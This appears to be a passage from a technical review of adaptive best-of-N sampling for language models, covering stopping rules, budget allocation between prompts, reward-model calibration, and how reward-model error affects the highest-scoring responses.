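Scaling-Law Guided search uses these predictions to choose between partial responses to a single prompt. It generates several openings of 100 tokens each, completes each opening $m$ times, scores the completions and predicts the best score that N completions of each opening would reach. It then gives all the remaining samples to the opening with the highest prediction. With a total budget of 1,000 samples, the recommended settings are about 66 completions for each of seven openings, which leaves roughly half the budget for the chosen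 opening. At this budget, the search first filters the openings by completing about 66 of them once each and keeping those whose completions scored highest.

Reward levels can be compared across openings because all the openings belong to the same prompt and share its arbitrary constant. They also need to be compared, because the search needs only one answer from all the openings, and an opening whose completions all score higher is a better choice even if its spread is no wider. In AdaBoN, each prompt needs its own answer, so only the gain on each prompt counts. Li and colleagues say that reward variance mostly determines how much an opening can improve, but they also prove that the search beats best-of-N when the openings have equal spreads and different means.

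The top tenth of 66 scores is only about seven responses, so one high score can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the top seven scores for an opening are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The predicted best score among 1,000 responses is then 3.0. If the highest score were 3.6 instead of 2.6, the prediction would rise by 1.2 points to 4.2. The mean of the top scores would rise slightly, but their standard deviation, which the formula multiplies by 3.6, would more than double.

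Li and colleagues prove that if the upper part of the distribution is normal, the prediction error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / m}$, plus a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. They checked this assumption on openings that one small language model wrote for competition mathematics problems. In two cases with 5,000 scores each, a normal curve fitted to the top fifth explained 99.6% and 99.9% of the variation. These checks support the assumption that the proxy reward's tail is normal in those two cases. Li and colleagues leave the reward model's errors to future work.

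A scheme can also use the same prediction to divide a budget between prompts. It draws a small pilot sample for each prompt, then chooses the allocation that maximises a weighted sum of the predicted best scores. The weights let a developer set how much a point on each prompt counts, whereas AdaBoN counts all points equally.

### Hard prompts and impossible ones

AdaBoN and Scaling-Law Guided search both have to generate many responses before they can adapt. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) predicts the gain from each sample using only the prompt. The method collects many scored responses to a training set of prompts and calculates the average gain from the first sample, the second, and so on. A small network then learns to predict these gains from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. At run time, a greedy procedure like AdaBoN's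 sets every prompt's budget before the language model writes any responses.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the network only has to predict one number, the probability $\lambda$ that a single response is correct. After $b$ samples, the next one has an expected gain of

$$\lambda (1 - \lambda)^b,$$

the chance that it is the first success. This is largest when $\lambda = 1/(b+1)$. A first sample is therefore worth most on the easiest prompts, and a tenth sample is worth most on prompts with a 10% success rate. Damani and colleagues saw this shift in their allocations, where small budgets went mainly to easy and medium prompts and large budgets mainly to hard ones.

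With this formula, small prediction errors also waste many samples. Suppose the network assigns a 1% success rate to a problem that the language model can never solve, while another problem has a true success rate of 10%. After 22 samples on the solvable problem, the expected gain from its next sample falls just below 0.01, so the impossible problem ranks higher. Its predicted gain then takes 69 samples to halve, and failures never correct the 1% estimate because the network reads only the prompt.

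In Damani and colleagues' coding experiments, half of the problems had a zero success rate, and the greedy version did worse than an equal split at large budgets. A second version sorts prompts into bins by predicted difficulty and gives every prompt in a bin the same number of samples, chosen in advance on held-out data. Impossible problems then share a bin with very hard ones, which keeps small prediction errors from leading to large budgets.

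For chat, the training targets are gains in a reward model's score, so the network learns how much that score tends to rise for a given kind of prompt, whether or not quality also rises.

The basic method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) samples prompts in rounds, without using predictions, and stops sampling each one once its best score reaches a set pass mark. The remaining budget goes to the prompts that have not yet passed. In the two-prompt example, this raises the expected total to 1.92, from 1.87 under the two-stage rule, because the easy prompt usually passes after one sample instead of using ten.

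Samples therefore go to prompts whose best score is still low in absolute terms. Zuo and Zhu assume in their analysis that a response is correct exactly when it reaches the pass mark, which is reasonable for unit tests and roughly so for good mathematics scorers. A reward model trained on comparisons shifts scores by a constant that differs between prompts, which could keep one prompt below the pass mark forever and let another pass at once. A wrong answer overrated enough to reach the pass mark would also end sampling on its prompt.

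Problems the model cannot solve never leave the pool, so Zuo and Zhu also tested other ways of choosing among the remaining prompts, and capped the number of samples for each prompt. One version prioritizes prompts whose responses vary a lot. This helped on the hardest problems, because when the model could not solve a problem, it often produced incomplete or badly formatted responses that resembled one another.

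### When to stop sampling one prompt

A stopping rule needs no batch of prompts, only a cost $c$ per sample in the same units as the reward. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response as a closed box in the Pandora's Box problem. Opening a box costs $c$ and reveals a reward, and the player keeps the best reward found. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in the 1970s. If all the boxes have the same known distribution, the best policy is to open them until a reward reaches the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

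$$\mathbb{E}[(R - \tau)_+] = c.$$

At that threshold, the expected gain from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it. The threshold doesn't depend on how many boxes the player has already opened, so a run of bad luck doesn't justify stopping.

When scores are normally distributed, the rule takes more samples if their standard deviation is larger. With a penalty of 0.01 points per sample, it takes on average 21 samples when the standard deviation is 0.5, 38 when it is 1 and 70 when it is 2. Adding a constant to every score moves the threshold by the same amount, so these averages don't change.

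When boxes differ, for example because they represent different language models, each has its own threshold, called its Gittins index. According to *The Gittins Index* (2025), the optimal policy opens the box with the highest index and stops once the best reward exceeds every remaining index. Opening the box with the largest expected improvement is simpler but can lead to a different choice of box. With a single language model and a single prompt, both methods stop at the same point.

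The distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it as they sample, using only the scores above the median. They convert each score $r$ to $e^r$ and fit an exponential distribution to the converted values. They then add a margin for uncertainty, which raises the threshold when there are few samples, so the rule keeps sampling until the estimate is stable.

Their rule also changes the unit of reward. It estimates a benchmark score $\kappa$, the 99th percentile of scores on the prompt, and gives a response with score $v$ an acceptance rate of

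$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^v}{e^v + e^\kappa},\ 1\right\}.$$

The rate is twice the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the response to one that scores at the benchmark, capped at 1. A response one point below the benchmark has a rate of 0.54, and one 0.2 points below has a rate of 0.90. Scores above the benchmark don't raise the rate further, so searching for the very highest scores has no benefit under this rule.

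The acceptance rate removes the prompt's arbitrary constant, but the number of samples still depends on the spread of the prompt's scores. In a simpler version of the rule, the user sets a target rate instead of a cost. If the target is 0.9, the scores are normal and the benchmark is known, a prompt with a spread of 1 needs about 60 samples on average. A prompt with a spread of 0.1 needs fewer than three, because almost any response is within a fraction of a point of the benchmark.

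A single high score raises both the best score and the benchmark, and it can make the rule more likely to stop sampling. Suppose ten scores have a median of 0 and the five above it are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Ignoring the uncertainty margins, the estimated benchmark is 1.6 and the best response has an acceptance rate of 0.69. If the top score is 3 instead of 1, the benchmark rises to 3.05, but the acceptance rate rises to 0.97 because the gap between the best score and the benchmark shrinks from 0.6 to 0.05.

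Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, use a Bayesian version of the same idea. They assume that the scores on a prompt are normal with unknown mean and spread, start with no prior information about either, and update after each response. The method needs three samples before it can make its first decision. After $k$ samples it continues if

$$h_{n,k}\!\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right) > \frac{c}{\sigma},$$

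where $\mu$ is the average score so far, $\sigma$ is the sample standard deviation times $\sqrt{1 + 1/k}$, and $n$ is the largest number of samples allowed. The function $h_{n,k}$ gives the value of continuing in units of $\sigma$, and a table computed in advance supplies it. It falls as the best score rises further above the average. It also takes account of samples after the next one, so the rule is more patient when much of the allowance remains.

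The first decision depends mostly on the spread of the scores. With only three scores, $(z-\mu)/\sigma$ always lies between 0.5 and 1, whereas $c/\sigma$ can take any positive value. A prompt therefore gets few samples whether its responses are all equally bad or all equally good.

After that, high and low outliers have opposite effects. The next table shows how an eleventh score changes the expected gain from the next sample under BEACON's statistical model. The first ten scores have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a best score of 1.5.

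| Eleventh score | Expected gain from the next sample |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.022 |
| −4, left as it is | 0.138 |
| −4, replaced with the average | 0.049 |

The high score and the low score widen the estimated spread equally. But the high score also becomes the new best, which is hard to beat, so the expected gain falls by almost two-thirds. The low score leaves the best score unchanged, so the expected gain more than doubles, even though a terrible response is poor evidence that an excellent one will soon follow.

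To keep one bad response from causing a long search, Wan and colleagues replace any score below the 1st percentile of the model's predicted distribution with the current average. They leave extreme high scores unchanged because those are the scores best-of-N is meant to find, so the filter does not correct a score that is too high. They list systematic reward model errors among the method's limitations.

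### Replacing scores with percentiles

BEACON subtracts its cost from raw scores, so the same cost means something different on a prompt or reward model with a larger scale. The rule of Jacobson and colleagues avoids this by working with each response's percentile within its prompt. They call this the CDF transformation, after the cumulative distribution function of the prompt's scores. If the scores are continuous and the best response so far is at percentile $u$, a further batch of $N$ responses has an expected gain of

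$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

Twenty more responses are worth 0.019 if the best so far is at the 95th percentile, and 0.0009 if it is at the 99th.

The rule draws at most two batches, because generating responses one at a time would keep users waiting. After the first batch, it compares the expected gain from a second with the cost of the extra responses and waiting time, which it predicts from how long the first batch took. Suppose each response costs 0.0003, each second costs 0.001, and the best response so far is at the 95th percentile. Twenty more responses cost 0.006 plus the waiting time. If the predicted wait is 5 seconds, the total is 0.011 and the second batch is worth drawing. If it is 20 seconds, the total is 0.026, which is more than the expected gain, so the rule stops. A slower first batch therefore lowers the best score needed to stop.

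The true percentile is unknown, so the rule first estimates it by the method of Kalayci and colleagues. Jacobson and colleagues found that this estimate is too high for the best response in a batch, which makes a second batch look less useful than it is. They correct it with a regression trained on other prompts that each had hundreds of scored responses. Because the gain formula is convex, using only the average percentile would still understate the gain, so the regression predicts a range of possible percentiles.

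If the percentiles are known exactly, the transformation removes every difference between prompts. The best percentile in the first batch then has the same distribution whether the prompt is easy or hard, and whether its responses are nearly identical or vary widely. A prompt therefore gets a second batch only because, by chance, its first batch contained no response near the top.

An adaptive scheme can save many samples just by stopping when it happens to draw a good response early. A rule that draws one response at a time and stops at the first one above percentile $u$ needs $1/(1-u)$ samples on average and returns a response with an average percentile of $(1+u)/2$. Fixed best-of-N returns an average percentile of $N/(N+1)$, which the stopping rule matches with an average of $(N+1)/2$ samples. To match best-of-40, it needs an average of 20.5 samples, a saving of 49%, even if all prompts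 are equally difficult. A reduction in samples is therefore not evidence that a scheme has identified which prompts are hard.

The stopping rule is equally likely to return any response above its cutoff, while best-of-N is more likely to return the highest-scoring ones. With the settings above, the returned response is in the top 0.1% 2.0% of the time under the stopping rule and 3.9% of the time under best-of-40.

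The transformation discards information about how much better the top responses are. Moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile counts the same whether it turns a wrong answer into a right one or only improves the wording. When a scorer estimates correctness, its scores already mean the same thing on every prompt, and Jacobson and colleagues point out that untransformed scores are then the right choice for maximising average accuracy.

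### What each rule responds to

The last table compares the rules. "Level" means how high a prompt's scores are overall, which includes an arbitrary constant when the reward model is trained on comparisons.

| Rule | Level | Spread | Best score so far | Use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoN (Raman and colleagues) | No effect | Wider attracts samples, especially near the top | Higher repels samples | Moves a fixed budget between prompts |
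| Scaling-Law Guided search (Li and colleagues) | Higher top scores attract samples, within one prompt | Wider among the top scores attracts samples | Higher attracts samples, as one of the top scores | Moves a fixed budget to one partial response |
| Trained predictor (Damani and colleagues) | No effect at run time | No effect at run time, but learned from past scores | No effect | Moves a fixed budget between prompts |
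| Pass mark (Zuo and Zhu) | Lower attracts samples | No direct effect in the basic version | Reaching the pass mark ends sampling | Moves a fixed budget between prompts |
| Acceptance rate (Kalayci and colleagues) | No effect | Wider prolongs sampling | Higher favours stopping | Saves samples |
| BEACON (Wan and colleagues) | No effect | Wider prolongs sampling | Higher favours stopping | Saves samples |
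| Two-batch percentile rule (Jacobson and colleagues) | No effect | No effect if percentiles are exact | Higher percentile favours stopping | Saves samples and waiting time |

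## How accurate are reward models among their highest scores?

Some, but not all, reward models are very inaccurate among their highest scores. In best-of-N experiments, almost all of the responses that one reward model scored in the top 1% on one benchmark were wrong, while another reward model's top responses were far better than average. Most evaluations test reward models on ordinary responses, where good models do well, but this reveals little about their accuracy on the few top-scoring responses that best-of-N returns.

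### Ranking, calibration and the top end

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a Bradley-Terry reward model is calibrated, judges prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of the pairs with a one-point margin. If a scorer that estimates correctness is calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins by predicted probability and compute

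$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average prediction in bin } b - \text{observed frequency in bin } b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. An ECE of 0.05 means that predictions are off by five percentage points on average.

ECE weights each bin by its size, so a low ECE can hide large errors among the highest scores. Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated on 99% of responses but gives the other 1% its highest score, 0.95, when only 45% of them are correct. The ECE is only 0.005, but best-of-100 returns one of these overrated responses 63% of the time.

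A low ECE doesn't imply good ranking either. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a scorer can reach an ECE of zero by giving every response the average success rate. They also note that best-of-N doesn't need calibrated scores, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the selected response the same. Most adaptive rules, however, depend on the size of the scores.

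Best-of-N depends on whether true reward still rises with the proxy score near the top, around the 99th percentile when N is 100. Gui and colleagues estimate this directly by measuring true reward at each percentile of a prompt's scores and averaging over prompts. Ranking accuracy over all pairs and expected calibration error (ECE) don't measure it.

Theoretical work often relies on average accuracy too. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical responses, and measures the model's error by how often it ranks pairs of responses incorrectly. Unlike squared error, this measure doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. However, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in expected true reward.

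### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a theorem about how the location of errors affects reinforcement learning, where training shifts a language model towards high-scoring responses. They assume that true rewards on each prompt are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reward is a function of the true reward with the same uniform distribution. The reward model can therefore put responses in the wrong order but cannot change the overall distribution of scores. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and $t(u)$ the true reward of the response with proxy reward $u$. Average true reward after training is then a weighted mean,

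$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, t(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv},$$

in which the weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the proxy reward. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so errors change what the training achieves without changing how far the model moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response at the top of the proxy scale counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom.

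Zhang and colleagues compare a "top c% wrong" reward model, which reverses the order of the best c% of responses, with a "worst c% wrong" model, which reverses the order of the worst c%. With the "top c% wrong" model, true quality looks acceptable while the KL divergence is small, then falls as the divergence grows. A "worst c% wrong" model that ranks only the best 10% correctly still comes close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence.

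The same comparison works for best-of-N if $N u^{N-1}$ replaces the exponential weight. The next table shows the average true percentile of the returned response for two faulty reward models and a perfect one.

| N | Best 10% in reverse order | Worst 90% in reverse order | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 90.9 |
| 30 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

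The reward model that reverses the order of the best 10% of responses ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, because it misranks only pairs with both responses in that 10%. The model that reverses the order of the worst 90% ranks 19% of pairs correctly, yet it gives better best-of-N results when N is 29 or more.

The table also shows that errors at the top can do little harm. The first model's result falls by less than three percentile points from its peak, because the response it scores highest is truly at the 90th percentile. In general the limit is $1 - c$, so the result in this example collapses only if the reward model reverses a large part of the range.

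Real reward models can make worse mistakes than the two reversals. For example, they can give the highest score to a worthless response, which the theorem covers. In the theorem, the proxy reward depends only on the true reward, so the theorem does not cover a reward model that scores two equally good responses differently, for instance because one is longer.

### What experiments find near the top

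Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for better and worse responses. They scored responses with a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria a response met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. For 1,000 prompts, they compared two responses and checked whether the one with the higher rubric score was the one GPT-4.1 itself preferred. The "high-reward" pairs came from Qwen3-8B, and the "low-reward" pairs came from its weaker base model.

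The rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% to 49.2% of the high-reward pairs and 66.2% to 69.8% of the low-reward pairs, depending on how GPT-4.1 had refined them. The experiment counted every tie as an error, so figures below 50% are not necessarily worse than guessing. If 30% of the high-reward pairs were ties, for example, an overall accuracy of 40.3% would mean 58% on the rest. Ties are likely when both responses are good. In one medical example, two responses each scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric, although only one recommended the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis. Such a tie means that the rubric failed to separate two good responses, not that it overrated a bad one.

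The "high-reward" responses here were ordinary responses from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, not the top few percent of one model's responses by score. Qwen3-8B was clearly stronger, since GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's responses to its responses only 4% to 11% of the time. Two responses from the stronger model may also be closer in quality, which would make them harder for any scorer to rank. The result is good evidence that rubrics discriminate less well between good responses, but only indirect evidence about the far tail of a learned reward model.

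Best-of-N curves give more direct evidence about that tail. With 512 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores more than 99% of the time, so its accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy within that 1%. Yu and colleagues found an accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard with OASST, which means almost all of the top 1% of responses were wrong. With 8,192 samples, the winner almost always comes from the top 0.1%. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, responses in that top 0.1% were much more accurate than ordinary ones on MATH when scored by Llama-RM, but less accurate than ordinary ones on GSM8K when scored by OASST.

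The size of an error matters as well, because a bad response needs a high score to win a large batch. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the average gap between scores when reward models misranked pairs on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. A Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3.1-8B made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.8 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that margin implies 98% confidence in the wrong response, so the errors were not confined to close calls. A model trained on graded preferences instead of wins and losses made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5. The two margins are not strictly comparable, because different training methods can produce scores on different scales.

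Some errors are also systematic, so selection could exploit them. RM-Bench, another benchmark of pairs, has a hard level that tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as style and length. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists results for eight conventional reward models, whose accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 92.2% at the easy level and from 42.1% to 62.8% at the hard level. The model that scored 42.1% had scored 94.3% on RewardBench. If a reward model favours a superficial feature, that feature will be more common among its highest-scoring responses than among ordinary ones. These pairs show the bias but not how often it determines which response scores highest in a large batch.

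### How well calibrated are ordinary scores?

On ordinary responses, some recent reward models are well calibrated. Peng and colleagues trained theirs on 186,000 examples of users' reactions to chatbot responses, which they graded from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They then tested whether the margin between two responses' scores predicts which response is better. They used half of RM-Bench's normal level to work out how to convert margins into probabilities, and tested the model on the other half. Its expected calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

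Peng and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher for pairs with larger margins. It was 87% on the half of the pairs with margins above 0.2, compared with about 77% overall. This supports the assumption behind adaptive sampling that a large gain in score is more likely to be a real improvement than a small one. However, the benchmark's pairs do not consist of the highest-scoring responses from large batches.

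*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts probabilities for different grades of quality. On RewardBench, its best version had 90.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.2%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the language model it started from.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found the same tendency across the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small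 error can ruin an answer.

Two details limit what this result can show about the top end. The ECE pools the predicted probabilities for all four responses, so a model that gave every response a 25% chance would have an ECE of zero even though it did no better than guessing. The formula for the probabilities divides each reward score by the sum of the four scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry model requires exponentials of the scores. If Thies and colleagues applied the formula to raw scores as written, the ECE would depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

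A reward model can rank answers well even when its scores are too high. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests a model that estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and uses that estimate as the reward in training. On the full training set, the estimates were slightly too low, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. On hard problems, the average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The ECE on those problems was 0.11, equal to the gap between the two averages, which means the estimates were too high in practically every bin. Even so, a randomly chosen correct answer scored above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time, and the paper reports no reward hacking during training.

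### Why error differs between prompts

A scorer with constant error rates will still be less trustworthy on hard prompts. Suppose it only marks answers as correct or incorrect. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate what share of the answers marked correct really are:

$$\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct, $a$ is the false-positive rate and $b$ is the share of correct answers that the scorer misses. If the scorer wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect answers and misses 10% of correct ones, the results are as follows.

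| Correct answers among all responses | Correct answers among those marked correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |

As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N with this scorer approaches the value in the right-hand column, because it picks at random among the accepted answers. On the hardest prompts, most accepted answers are wrong, even though the scorer is no worse at judging individual answers there.

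The same score can therefore mean different things on different prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that, for reward models in general, no single conversion from scores to probabilities can be right for both coding questions and creative writing.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) measured how large this effect can be in document search, where a language model judged which documents met the criteria for each query. Converting Bradley-Terry scores to probabilities without allowing for each query's scale gave an expected calibration error of 0.371, compared with 0.017 for a model that estimated the scale. The correction didn't change the order of documents within any query, so almost all of the calibration error came from comparisons between queries. Scoring documents differs from scoring chatbot responses, but Bradley-Terry scores have the same ambiguity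 in both settings.

Ordinary benchmarks miss this problem because they compare responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) instead pools responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores and measures their average quality. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores can change that average without changing how accurately that prompt's responses are ranked. The test is therefore relevant to rules that compare scores across prompts, such as using the same pass mark for every prompt.

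In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on human preferences about helpfulness. They scored 100 responses to each of 10 random chat prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts, the points lay far from the diagonal line that would indicate perfect calibration by the paper's definition, and the size of the deviation varied between prompts.

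Under that definition, a calibrated score equals the response's percentile within its prompt. Even a perfect measure of quality would fail this test if quality followed a normal distribution, because its scores would bunch in the middle. The plots therefore show that the distribution of scores has a different shape on different prompts, which affects any rule that uses the spread of scores or the gaps between them. Because the plots don't include a measure of true quality, they can't show whether the high scores are wrong.

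### Overestimation by process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers often read the score as the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach a correct answer. Park and colleagues tested this by generating many continuations from partial solutions and counting how many ended correctly. The next table gives results for one leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on partial solutions from six language models. Problems from the AIME competition are much harder than those in the MATH-500 benchmark.

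| Model writing the solutions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | ECE, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9% | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 |

Overestimation accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and at least 96% on AIME. The ECE was higher on AIME for five of the six models, usually by a wide margin. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weaker models and harder problems. The table supports the claim about weaker models on MATH-500 but not on AIME, where the most accurate model, R1-Qwen-7B, had the largest error and the least accurate, Llama-3.2-1B, had the smallest. This may be because the stronger models' failed attempts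 on AIME looked more like competent reasoning and so received higher scores.

In some of the tests, many errors were close to +1. An error that large requires a score near 1 and a chance of success near 0, so some of the highest scores went to solutions that were almost certain to fail.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of such errors. Let $r$ be the score of a partial solution, $q_1$ the chance of success if the model that produced the training data continues it, and $q_2$ the chance if the model in use continues it. Then

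$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first term is the reward model's prediction error, and the second reflects the difference between the two language models. If the training data came from a stronger model, the second term is usually positive, so even a perfectly trained reward model will overestimate a weaker model's chances of success.

Their experiments used mathematics problems with images. When the problems resembled the training data and the same language model continued the solutions, the errors were centred on zero. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset held out of training. With a weaker language model, the scores were too high on average even for familiar types of problem, and the bias was greater on unfamiliar ones. How much a process reward model overestimates therefore depends on the problems and on the language model that continues the solutions.

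The second cause disappears once a solution is complete, because the answer is then right or wrong regardless of which model wrote it. Park and colleagues measured overestimation on partial solutions, so their results may overstate the problem for best-of-N, which scores complete responses. Their results apply fully to methods that allocate samples by scoring unfinished solutions.

### What has not been measured

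None of these studies reports how true quality changes within the top 1% of scores on individual prompts. Gui and colleagues measure true reward by score percentile, but they average over prompts, and the best-of-N curves are also averages. An adaptive rule requires information about each prompt, because a reward model whose top scores are accurate on average could still be badly wrong on the prompts that receive the most samples.

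Measuring a reward model's accuracy among its highest scores would require many samples. Finding 100 responses in the top 1% for one prompt takes about 10,000 samples, and if half of those 100 were correct, the estimate of their accuracy would still have a standard error of five percentage points. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, so the main difficulty is generating enough of them. For open-ended tasks, the reliability of the judges is a further limit. Balashankar and colleagues cite agreement rates between human raters that are often below 77% on the dialogue and summarisation data they used, and two excellent responses are probably harder to compare than two typical ones.

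## When does error win the upper tail?

On a single prompt, the highest-scoring response is usually both better than average and overrated. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the true quality of that response keeps rising with N, although more slowly than its score. True quality stops rising when very large errors are too common, and it can fall below that of a random response when the errors vary more among bad responses than among good ones.

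### Normal errors slow the gain without reversing it

Write the proxy reward of a response as

$$R = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that over responses to one prompt, $Q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and $E$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, independent of $Q$. The spread of the scores is then $\sigma = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}$, and responses with score $r$ have an average quality of

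$$\mu + \lambda (r - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

Best-of-N selects using only the scores, so the formula also holds for the winner. The winner's expected score is $\mu + \sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, written $E(N)$ in the first section. Its expected quality is therefore $\mu + \lambda \sigma m_N$, and its expected error is $(1-\lambda)\sigma m_N$. Quality accounts for a fraction $\lambda$ of the expected score gain for every N.

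The next table sets $\tau = 1$. The second column follows from a standard formula for normal variables, $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt\lambda)/\pi$.

| Error spread, ε | Random pairs ranked correctly | Real share of the gain, λ | Quality gain and error, N = 100 | Quality gain and error, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 80% | 2.24 and 0.56 | 2.90 and 0.72 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 1.77 and 1.77 | 2.29 and 2.29 |
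| 2 | 65% | 20% | 1.12 and 4.49 | 1.45 and 5.80 |

A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, a respectable result on many benchmarks, would thus overstate the winner's gain by a factor of two. Quality still rises from left to right in every row, even the last, where four-fifths of the gain in score is error.

The overestimate is an example of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named in a study of business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Then

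$$R_i - Q_i \;\ge\; R_i - Q_j \;\ge\; R_j - Q_j,$$

because $j$ has the higher true value and $i$ the higher estimate. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, averages zero or more.

Only the part of the error that differs between responses affects which one is selected. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount is an arbitrary constant and doesn't change their ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time and the chosen option is overestimated on average, whereas if the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero.

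Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula for $\lambda$ on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the one with the highest accuracy on a small test set won. They then measured how much of the winner's lead over the average rewrite survived on other questions. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived, depending on the setting. Across all the test sizes they tried, the normal formula's prediction of the surviving share was off by 0.064 on average. The errors came from using few test questions, so they were close to the independent noise that the formula assumes. There is less reason to expect a reward model's errors to be independent of quality, because they come from what the model learned.

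### What heavy tails change

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$, and a light tail otherwise. For a standard normal variable, a value above 5 has only about a 3 in $10^{17}$ chance of also being above 10. If the tail shrinks as $1/x^3$, which makes it heavy, the chance is one in eight. (Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" in another sense, for scores that crowd near the top of a fixed range.)

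The tail matters because a high score can come from high quality or a large error. Suppose a score is 10 points above average, and quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely explanation is 5 points from quality and 5 from error, because two 5-point deviations together are far more likely than a single 10-point deviation. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the most likely explanation is an error of about 10 points on a response of ordinary quality.

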